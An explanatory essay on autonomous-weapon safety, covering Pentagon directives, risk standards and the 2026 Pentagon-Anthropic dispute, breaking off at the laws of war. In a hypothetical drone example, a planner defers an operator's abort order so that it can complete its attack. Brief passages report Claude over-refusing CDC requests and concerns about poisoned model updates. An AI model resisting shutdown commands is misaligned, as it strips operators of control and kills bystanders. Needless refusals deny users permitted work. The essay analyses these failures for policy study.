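# What Makes an Autonomous Weapon Unsafe: Unintended Targets, Loss of Operator Control and Malfunction

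## Three definitions of an unsafe weapon, and two meanings of "bug"

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Armed forces have had such weapons for decades, including missiles that home in on radar signals and defences that shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones use artificial intelligence to recognise what they attack. Critics and defenders agree that some of these weapons could be unsafe, but they mean different things by "unsafe". They may mean that a weapon strikes people or things nobody meant to strike, that its operators cannot stop or direct it, or that it malfunctions. An engineer may suspect that all three complaints amount to saying the weapon is buggy, but whether that is right depends largely on what "bug" means.

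### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs how the Pentagon develops and uses such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon kept the definition from its 2012 directive, dropping only the word "human" before "operator", and still defines an operator as a person. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the "standard view" because the International Committee of the Red Cross and many states and scholars hold some version of it.

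The Harpy, an Israeli drone, has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats it as arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's test. The same analysis cites the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence described it as an autonomous loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to crash into. Its sensors and software let it work where jamming has cut off radio control, and it reportedly uses AI to perceive, select and attack targets with no operator involved. The V2U has more room for mistakes than the Harpy because it has to distinguish a target from its surroundings, which is harder than detecting a radar's signal.

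Whether the V2U counts as autonomous depends on the definition. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but says nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy". The second phrase sets a higher standard. It describes a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition doesn't require any of the planning. A weapon only has to pick a target and attack it, so a drone from the 1990s qualifies.

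The Pentagon's verb "select" is also ambiguous. *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) quotes an interview for the Future of Life Institute in which the researcher Heather Roff asked, "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The Pentagon's current glossary defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, which is closer to detecting than to deciding. That is probably the better reading for machines. Lundgren and Wood argue that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in the sense that matters to law or ethics.

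### What the operator still does

The Pentagon classifies weapons by how much of the targeting they leave to a person. With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the target or a specific group of targets, and the weapon may do nearly everything else, including tracking the target, timing the shot and steering to impact. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 drone raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal. A group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. A weapon programmed to attack any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because it chooses its own targets.

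An operator-supervised weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop the attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The Pentagon classes it as one kind of autonomous weapon. Academic writers say a human is "in the loop" for roughly the semi-autonomous case and "on the loop" for the supervised one. If a weapon is fully autonomous and unsupervised, the operator's role ends once it is activated.

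The same hardware can operate at any of these levels. Anduril, an American arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. According to Just Security, the choice to let a weapon act alone matters as much as its ability to do so. An armed force could therefore move such a weapon from one level to the next by changing its orders, with little or no change to the code.

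### Why each definition of "unsafe" attracts people

The Department of Defense uses the term "unintended engagement" for force that hits people or things the commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage. Defining safety this way is appealing because the definition is based on the harm itself, so people can tell that a weapon hit a hospital without examining how the weapon works.

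The definition also fits what worries soldiers about ground combat. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a child crouching by a roadside who could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Ramos argues that people interpret such a scene by inferring intent, while software compares pixels with learned patterns. But Ramos's own worst mistake involved no autonomous weapon. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan, radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all led Ramos's Ranger platoon to the same conclusion. Ramos authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. So an investigator who finds that an engagement was unintended still has to find out what went wrong.

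Defining safety by operator control is appealing because a person who can call off an attack can catch every other sort of error, including errors that no tester foresaw. There is also a moral argument for it. Roff and Richard Moyes, in a 2016 paper for the campaign group Article 36, listed a capacity for timely human intervention among the elements of "meaningful human control", and Roff told Conn that a commander cannot hand a moral obligation over to a machine. The definition needs some care, though, because an artillery shell cannot be recalled once fired, and few people call shells unsafe for that reason. The concern is losing control of a weapon that still has targets to choose.

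Engineers most naturally define an unsafe weapon as one that malfunctions, meaning that it stops performing the function it was built for. They can test for a malfunction before anyone gets hurt, trace it to a part or a line of code, and repair it. The definition also suits people who see nothing wrong with autonomy in itself, because it implies that an unsafe weapon should be repaired rather than banned. The Pentagon counts malfunction as one of many causes of what it calls "failure".

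These definitions overlap, but a weapon can meet one without meeting all of them. A drone that loses its radio link and then destroys the tank its users sent it to destroy is out of its operators' control, but it has not hit an unintended target. A drone whose warhead fails to go off has malfunctioned but harmed nobody.

### Four ways to lose control

The simplest way for operators to lose control is for the radio link to fail. Electronic warfare, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut it, and according to CSIS most of today's unmanned systems then fall out of the sky or drift off course, which usually ends the attack. But earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could already pursue a selected target after losing the connection, and a drone that selects its own targets can go on to attack things its operator has never seen. A lost link is therefore more dangerous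 to bystanders when the weapon is better able to keep operating through jamming. The Pentagon's directive partly addresses this by requiring a weapon to stop or request further input if it cannot stay within the time, area and other limits its operators intended.

An enemy can also take over the weapon, which may then respond perfectly to the enemy's commands. Or the enemy can steer it with false navigation signals or decoys, without touching its software. In June 2026, after the White House had ordered a revision of the Pentagon's directive within 90 days, US Senator Gallego (2026) warned that if an accident could make American forces lose their bases or overflight rights in a host country, adversaries have a motive to cause one by manipulating systems that the Pentagon fielded in haste.

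Sometimes events move too fast for the operator, even though the link holds and no enemy interferes. The right to intervene is of little use to an operator who has only half a second to do so. The Pentagon's examples of supervised weapons include defences against saturation attacks, in which many missiles or drones arrive at once, and operators have the least time to intervene in those conditions. An order can also become outdated more slowly. In a hypothetical case in Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The drones may still be following the order, but the formation that the commander approved as a target no longer exists, and it is unclear whether they should hunt the tanks individually.

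The remaining possibility is resistance to operators, where the system works against its operator's commands. The order arrives in time and from the right person, but the weapon's pursuit of a goal keeps it from taking effect. This would usually be a case of misalignment, in which a system competently pursues a goal that its makers or users did not intend.

A weapon could resist its operators after they had launched it and given it a goal, when they wanted it to stop. Resistance can sound like science fiction partly because it brings to mind a weapon that starts fighting on its own. In 2016 Roff cited the British Ministry of Defence's name for that scenario, the Empty Hangar Problem, and she is surely right that nobody expects to walk into a hangar and find that an autonomous plane has decided to go to war. Resistance doesn't require that, but it does require some ability to plan. When Roff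 coded 284 weapon systems by their capabilities, she found that few, if any, could set goals or make plans, though she also saw militaries starting to give their systems more tasks and vaguer ones.

### Two senses of "bug"

Engineers write down what a system must do in a specification. In the narrow sense, a bug is any way the built system departs from its specification. For example, a drone has a bug in this sense if its specification requires it to ignore vehicles marked with a red cross, but it attacks one because a programmer mistyped a condition. Anyone with the specification and the drone can, in principle, check whether they match.

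In the broad sense, a bug is any difference between how the system behaves and what its makers or users intended. A drone can meet every line of its specification and still have a bug in this sense, because something was left out of the specification or because its users gave it an instruction whose consequences they had not thought through.

According to the reduction claim, every unsafe weapon is unsafe because it is buggy, so unsafety is not a separate kind of failure. If "bug" is meant in the narrow sense, this is a bold claim about engineering, and a single unsafe weapon that matches its specification would refute it. The claim is much harder to refute if "bug" is meant in the broad sense, perhaps because it is then a much weaker claim.

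One accident in several versions shows the difference. Suppose that an army sends a loitering drone to a stretch of front to destroy armoured vehicles. An operator watches its video feed and can order it by radio to abort. The specification allows the classifier, the software that sorts vehicles into types, to mistake one civilian vehicle in 500 for an armoured one. It also tells the drone to finish its attack if the link drops. The drone hits a bus, for one of these reasons:

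- Coding error: a programmer swapped two labels, so the software files buses under troop carriers.
- Classifier error: the code is correct, but the bus is muddy and half hidden by trees, and the classifier takes it for a troop carrier. Mistakes like this stay within the tested rate of one in 500.
- Loose target rule: the users told the drone to attack any large vehicle on a certain road after dark, because they expected only enemy armour there. The bus fits the rule.
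- Lost abort: the classifier makes one of its permitted mistakes, and the operator sees the bus and orders the drone to abort. A ridge blocks the signal, and the drone finishes the attack.
- Opposed abort: the classifier makes the same mistake, the operator sends the same order, and it arrives. The drone's planner, the software that chooses its next moves, ranks plans by how many armoured vehicles it expects to destroy. An aborted attack scores zero, so the planner adopts a plan that puts off processing the order until after impact.

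| Version | Unintended target | Loss of operator control | Malfunction | Narrow bug | Broad bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier error | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Loose target rule | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lost abort | Yes | Yes (link fails) | No | No | Yes |
| Opposed abort | Yes | Yes (resistance) | Arguable | Only if the specification requires the drone to obey aborts | Yes |

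In the versions without an abort order, the operator had a working link and enough time to intervene, but noticed nothing wrong and so did not use that control. The classifier error is not a narrow bug because it falls within the specification's permitted rate of one mistake in 500. The attack on the bus is still a broad bug because the makers expected such mistakes but did not intend them.

The opposed abort is the hardest row to classify. If the specification reads "the drone shall break off its attack on receiving an abort order", the planner has violated it and the drone has a narrow bug. If the specification requires only a working receiver that passes orders on to the planner, every component has met its requirements. The same passengers die in both cases, and only the wording of the specification differs. Whether the drone malfunctioned is also arguable, because it performed one function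 its makers built it for, destroying what it took for armoured vehicles, but failed at another, stopping on command.

The columns for unintended targets and broad bugs match in every row. This is partly because nobody in the example ever wants the bus hit, and partly because both definitions compare what the weapon does with what people intended.

### Broken weapons and uncontrollable ones

The drone with swapped labels still counts as an autonomous weapon here, and so would one whose targeting computer had crashed. A strict reader of the Pentagon's wording could object to the second case, because the wording covers weapons that "can" select and engage targets, and a drone with a dead computer cannot. Lundgren and Wood admit that this may look like a quibble but argue that it matters for law, because a regulation with that wording would, strictly read, stop covering a weapon when it broke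 down. Their own definition therefore covers machine-based weapon systems that can identify, select and engage targets "if properly functioning". Under this definition, a weapon counts if its designers built it to do these things, even if it is currently unable to. Without such a clause, a weapon whose targeting had failed completely would no longer count as autonomous, and nobody could cite it as an example of an unsafe autonomous weapon.

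Lundgren and Wood also warn against the opposite mistake of making danger part of the definition. If a weapon counted as autonomous only when it kept learning in the field and could alter its own program, testers almost certainly could not establish beforehand how it would behave. The laws of war require states to review new weapons, and they forbid attacks with weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. Every autonomous weapon would therefore be unlawful by definition, when its lawfulness ought to be settled by argument. So Lundgren and Wood reject any definition of autonomy that makes a system impossible to control, understand or predict, wherever a reasonable alternative exists.

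Lundgren and Wood mainly criticize a definition that Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022, and here the criticism seems too harsh. Taddeo and Blanchard require that the weapon be able to change its internal states, which a thermostat can do, and add only that it "may also" be able to change its own rules. The general warning still holds, even though this definition is a poor example. If "autonomous" meant "beyond control", loss of control would be a trait of every autonomous weapon, not a way for one to fail. The reduction claim would then be false in the narrow sense, and no one would need to compare a weapon with its specification to show it. Lundgren and Wood would still let people treat self-modifying weapons as a subclass, and they suggest that this subclass may be worth banning in advance.

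## How the Pentagon defines failure, and its dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense bases its policy on autonomous weapons mostly on what users want, which is also what determined whether the drone that hit the bus had hit an unintended target. Whether the drone had a narrow bug depended instead on its specification. The department first issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in 2023. Both versions aim to make failures that could cause unintended engagements rarer and less harmful, so much of what they cover depends on how the glossary defines "failure" and "unintended engagement". In 2026 the Pentagon also had a public dispute with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over whether the military could use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Each side thought the other's position was dangerous, but they were worried about different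 dangers.

### What counts as a failure

The Department of Defense defines a failure as an "actual or perceived" loss or degradation of what a system is meant to do, or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". This covers both senses of "bug", since a weapon fails if it departs from its design or if it follows its design but does something nobody intended. A perceived loss also counts, so it is a failure if a crew wrongly believes that its air defences can no longer tell friend from foe, presumably because the crew may then switch them off.

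The department also says that the causes of failure include malfunctions, software coding errors, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, degraded communications, cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

Only some of these causes involve a bug in the narrow sense. A coding error does, and a malfunction normally does too, since specifications require parts to keep working. An enemy who slips a doctored chip into the supply chain also creates a narrow bug, though a deliberate one. But a decoy works because the weapon's seeker homes in on anything that looks enough like a target, as it was built to do. Similarly, when an operator types in the wrong coordinates, the weapon works as designed but strikes the wrong place.

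The Pentagon's drafters had in effect rejected the narrow version of the reduction claim by 2012, when the Department of Defense published a list of causes of failure almost identical to today's. Finding coding errors is accordingly only a small part of the work they ordered. The armed services must test hardware and software, train operators, write doctrine, guard against tampering, and build controls that show clearly which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself.

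### Safety relative to the user's intent

The Department of Defense calls an engagement unintended if the weapon hits something that commanders or operators did not mean to target. A drone strike that destroys a hospital is therefore an unintended engagement if the commander meant to hit the depot next door, but not if the commander ordered the drone to destroy the hospital. Deliberately striking the hospital would very likely be a war crime, and the department's directive separately requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to obey the law of war.

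The definition leaves some cases open. A commander may approve a strike on a school, believing it is a barracks. The commander meant to hit that building but did not mean to hit a school, and the glossary does not specify whether such a strike counts as intended. It also names commanders and operators together without specifying whose intent counts when they disagree, for example when an operator deliberately fires on a house that the commander wanted to spare.

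The definition of an unintended engagement does not mention the people who built the weapon, so their intentions do not affect whether an engagement counts as unintended, though they matter to whether a system has failed, because a system can fail by not performing "as designed".

In 2023 the Pentagon added a sentence to its directive on autonomous weapons about how much failure it will tolerate. Minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not pushing the risk as low as possible "by never engaging targets". This is reasonable as far as it goes, since the surest way to prevent unintended engagements is not to use the weapon at all. But it means that a weapon with a known rate of killing the wrong people can satisfy the policy. The directive contains no figure for an acceptable rate. It has the under secretary for research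 and engineering oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it ties the standard of testing to how bad an unintended engagement could be.

The added sentence also narrows what the policy is trying to prevent. The glossary defines failure as widely as the broad sense of "bug", so a warhead that fails to explode plainly counts. But reducing failure now means reducing unintended engagements, and a dud causes none.

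### The rule on deactivation

The 2023 directive incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. Under the "Governable" principle, the Department of Defense undertakes to build AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody has to prove that a component broke before shutting a system down, because unintended behaviour is enough. The principle requires builders to provide a way to switch the system off, but it doesn't require a commander to use it.

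The principle could settle the case of the drone whose planner delayed processing an abort order. If the Pentagon wrote the principle into the drone's specification, the delay would be a bug in the narrow sense. Specification writers can turn broad bugs into narrow ones this way if they foresee the behaviour well enough to describe it.

The Pentagon apparently did not expect to foresee every problem. It requires testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". Before a weapon that needs senior approval goes into service, officials must also confirm that programmers can change it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. Reprogramming is meant to prevent that behaviour from recurring, whereas a stop command deals with the engagement under way.

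### From "loss of control" to "interference"

For anyone who defines safety by operator control, the biggest difference between the two versions is that the later one dropped a phrase about loss of control. In 2012 the Department of Defense wanted systems robust enough that failures would seldom cause unintended engagements or "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". Several other passages in the 2012 version mention loss of control without adding "to unauthorized parties", so they could also cover a weapon that nobody controlled.

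In 2023 the drafters replaced this language with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system". The new wording is broader in one way, because it covers an enemy who jams a drone without gaining control of it. But it doesn't cover cases where no unauthorised party is involved, such as when a ridge blocks the radio signal or a planner works around a command. The Pentagon can still call both cases failures, and its list of causes includes degraded communications, but it no longer names loss of control as a separate outcome to prevent.

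The 2023 directive also dropped a related rule. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to make sure that a weapon that lost communications would not start choosing targets that an authorised person had not selected. The deletion may have changed little, because a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would have an autonomous mode, and the directive requires three senior officials to approve most weapons with such a mode before development and again before fielding. But engineers now have to work out what to build from the directive's definitions.

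Human Rights Watch objected to the removal of the word "control", which it prefers because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to restrain a weapon. An unnamed Pentagon official replied at a briefing that the drafters removed it "for technical accuracy", since people kept asking how control differed from judgment, and that it was cleaner to focus on requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This explains the deletion poorly, because the 2012 phrase was about an enemy taking over a weapon, which nobody would confuse with a commander's judgment. Human Rights Watch also has a point that the directive still does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate or who decides.

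Human Rights Watch's other main objection concerns unintended engagements. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target, and the 2023 definition covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the change leaves out unintended damage to things the weapon was not aimed at, such as damage to civilian infrastructure that later harms civilians. The Pentagon official answered that the drafters wanted to broaden the definition, so that hitting anything the weapon was not designed to target would count as unintended in some way. Both versions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage, which covers much of what worries Human Rights Watch, but "against" is an odd word to choose if the drafters wanted a broader definition.

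Human Rights Watch also noticed weaker wording about testing. In 2012 testing was supposed to "ensure" that systems were robust, and in 2023 it was supposed to give "sufficient confidence" that they were. The 2023 wording is more accurate for software that makes statistical errors, since no amount of testing can rule out every mistake. But someone in the Pentagon must still decide how much confidence is enough, and outsiders have little way to check that decision. A Pentagon spokesperson reportedly acknowledged in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review, and in 2023 the official at the briefing would not discuss individual weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

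The drafters mostly defended the new version by playing down the changes. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, described them to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", and according to Breaking Defense he attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. He also said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Edwards (2023) reported a stronger claim from Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, that the update would help the United States stay the global leader in safety as well as in developing and fielding new systems. The text gives her claim some support. Human Rights Watch itself welcomed a new requirement that weapons finish their attacks within a set area and other limits their operators intended, where the 2012 version had mentioned only time.

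Much of the disagreement is about whether to ban some autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch wants a ban on weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control and on autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that the right level of risk for these weapons may be one at which they never engage a target. The Pentagon assumes that commanders need the weapon and asks how to make it safe enough to use.

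### Hazards, mishaps and the bus

The 2023 directive refers engineers to Military Standard 882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard for everything from trucks to missiles, to judge what is "safe enough". The 2012 version of the directive did not cite this standard. It defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Taken literally, this definition would make every working weapon unsafe, since weapons are meant to cause death and damage.

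The standard's definition of a mishap avoids this problem because it covers events that cause *unintentional* death, injury or damage. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. It can exist without anything being broken, as when a correctly built drone flies over a road full of buses.

Engineers grade the risk from each hazard by how bad the mishap could be and how likely it is. The standard has four categories of severity, and the worst, "catastrophic", includes any hazard that could kill someone. Probability levels run from "frequent" down to "improbable", with a further level for eliminated hazards. A table combines the two into a risk rating of high, serious, medium or low.

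The drone in the bus example had a classifier that could mistake one civilian vehicle in 500 for an armoured one and still meet its specification. Suppose that it examines 20 civilian vehicles on a mission before it meets any real armour, that its mistakes are independent of each other, and that nobody aborts the attack. The chance that it attacks at least one of the civilian vehicles is

1 − (499/500)²⁰ ≈ 0.039,

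or about 4%. The standard normally counts probability over the life of an item, and a drone that destroys itself in its attack has a life of one mission. In the standard's sample figures, a chance between 1% and 10% is "probable". Since passengers could die, the severity is catastrophic, and a probable catastrophe has a risk rating of high.

This table shows how much better the classifier would have to be to get a lower rating, on the same assumptions:

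| Probability level | Chance per mission | Risk rating if someone could die | Classifier's error rate per civilian vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | Worse than about 1 in 190 |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | About 1 in 190 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | About 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20,000 |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 0.1% | Serious | About 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 20 million |
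| Improbable | Less than 1 in a million | Medium | Better than about 1 in 20 million |

The drone passes every test in its specification, but its risk is still rated "high". Its makers would have to cut its error rate to one-fortieth of the permitted rate even to lower the rating to "serious". A weapon with a high rating is still allowed if a more senior official accepts the risk, and that official may decide that destroying the enemy's tanks justifies it.

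An army could also lower the risk without changing the classifier. Under the standard, engineers should eliminate a hazard by design if they can and rely on warnings and training only as a last resort. Programming the drone to fly only over a stretch of front with no civilian traffic would remove most of the danger to buses, even though the classifier would be as error-prone as before. This suggests that making a weapon safe involves more than debugging it.

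But the numbers are less precise than they look. Hardware engineers can often estimate how likely a part is to fail from records of similar parts. The standard warns that past data cannot establish how likely a software function is to fail, so it also grades software by how much control it has over dangerous equipment. The top grade, "autonomous", is for software that can cause a mishap before anyone or anything else can intervene. If the mishap could kill, developers have to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Analysing the code reveals little about a trained classifier, because what it labels a tank depends on a huge set of numbers learned from examples. The one-in-500 figure would have to come from tests, and it could be badly wrong on a muddier road than the testers used.

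### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The Pentagon may soon replace the 2023 wording. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days. CSIS adds that the secretary must then review it every year to keep up with what AI can do. The deadline passed on September 3, and no new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text still applies.

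The order came after the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, required in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, this requirement implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints. The memorandum calls on agencies to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfare.

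Just Security favours clearer definitions over an overhaul, and one of its examples exposes a gap in the Pentagon's definition of an unintended engagement. AI systems have begun to help plan operations well before anyone aims a weapon. If such a system recommends the wrong building and an officer approves it, a semi-autonomous missile can hit exactly the target the officer selected. The error lies in software that may not be part of the weapon. A new directive could cover that software by treating the whole chain of programs that leads to a strike as a weapon system, as CSIS recommends.

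The Pentagon has described its existing policy rather loosely. It said in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. The directive requires only appropriate human judgment, not a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also placed responsibility for lawful use on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't make the software more reliable.

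### Why Anthropic refused

Anthropic began supplying Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies in 2024, on terms that forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled on Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

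Anthropic's main argument on autonomous weapons was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon in emails that, based on Claude's training and testing, the company did not believe the model was safe for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He wrote in January 2026 that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not meant to second-guess how the military conducts operations. He argued in a public statement on February 26 that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

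Anthropic's argument is about malfunction only in a loose sense. It did not claim that Claude departed from a specification, and part of its point was that it had not built Claude for this function. Its usage policy rules out applications "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". Anthropic expected Claude to make mistakes that neither the company nor the military intended, which would be bugs in the broad sense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that large language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when the models act with little supervision.

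Anthropic also had reasons besides reliability for keeping the limits. Amodei had written about the danger of AI-enabled totalitarianism, and the company maintained that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values. A better model might one day resolve the concern about reliability, but the other objections would apply even if Claude never made a mistake.

### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a risk

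Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He objected to giving a supplier a veto, but did not suggest that the models were unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. At the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems.

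Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memorandum that justified the designation. He argued that the company wanted "an operational veto". He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He later cited as evidence a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of their limits.

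Michael warned mainly about losing control to a supplier, rather than to an enemy or the machine itself. He also warned that Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic fed it new data, which is closer to malfunction. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the administration, made the argument about control more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objected to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander who can't be sure a system will stay available does have a problem, even if the system works perfectly.

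How serious the problem was depends on what Anthropic could do. The company submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. It also cannot see what military users type. A deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they approve it. The limits on use were promises in a contract, with no technical means of enforcing them. Breaking them might have led to a legal dispute, but Claude would have kept working.

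The government changed its argument as these facts came out. On March 17 Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A second declaration a week later omitted that claim and focused on future updates, and the government's lawyers then warned that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version. This concern is harder to dismiss, because a supplier does control what it puts into the next model, and testers may miss a well-hidden flaw. The Pentagon's own list of causes of failure also includes infiltration of the supply chain. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box AI model, and Judge Lin observed that many suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. The government's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

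### The August and September rulings

On August 27, 2026, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The statute behind this designation covers adversaries who might sabotage a sensitive system, maliciously add an "unwanted function" to it or otherwise subvert it. She read it as aimed at covert acts and hacks, not an openly stated position on contract terms. She also found signs that the government's reasons were a pretext. For instance, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

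Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged that exclusion separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against the company two to one on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's conclusion that the department "had ample support" for treating Claude's continued use in its information systems as a national-security risk covered by the act. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, considered it part of the secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

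The rulings can both stand because they concern different statutes. The August judgment struck down one designation, and the government had already conceded that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's order barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned that American companies could otherwise be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

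The legal question in both cases was whether Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk. A final victory for either side would therefore not test the company's original safety argument, which was about whether Claude is reliable enough to choose whom to kill.

### When makers and users want different things

Anthropic and the Pentagon could both have been right, because a model can be too unreliable to control a weapon while its supplier has too much influence over how the military uses it. These problems have different remedies. Keeping a person in charge of each attack, or keeping the model out of autonomous weapons until it improves, can reduce the danger from its mistakes. The Pentagon can limit a supplier's influence by changing suppliers or insisting on a contract without restrictions, but neither step makes a model more reliable.

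The dispute also shows that the broad sense of "bug", which covers any departure from what a system's makers *or* users intended, is hard to apply when the two disagree. Usually they want the same thing. In 2025, however, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude was refusing some of their requests. They were using the ordinary commercial version, which has safeguards suited to the general public, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A maker and a military customer might not settle a refusal so easily. If a company trained a model to refuse to select human targets, and an army bought it to select them, the model would have a bug in the broad sense whether it refused, against the army's intentions, or complied, against the company's.

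The Pentagon avoids this result by counting only the intentions of commanders and operators when it decides whether an engagement was unintended. This rule gives a definite answer, and it is the rule one would expect the weapon's buyer to choose. To say that every unsafe weapon is buggy in the broad sense, an engineer would also have to choose whose intentions count, and inspecting the weapon could not settle that choice.

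## How treaty talks and the laws of war define an unacceptable weapon

The Pentagon decides whether an engagement was unintended by comparing what a weapon hit with what its users meant to hit. The laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, hold users to an outside standard that covers what they aimed at, how much civilian harm they expected, and what they did to reduce it. These laws have no rule specifically for autonomous weapons. Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than ten years about whether to add one, and China, the Red Cross and a UN group of experts have each proposed a different boundary between acceptable and unacceptable weapons.

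### The legal tests

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but its central rules on protecting civilians also bind states as customary law.

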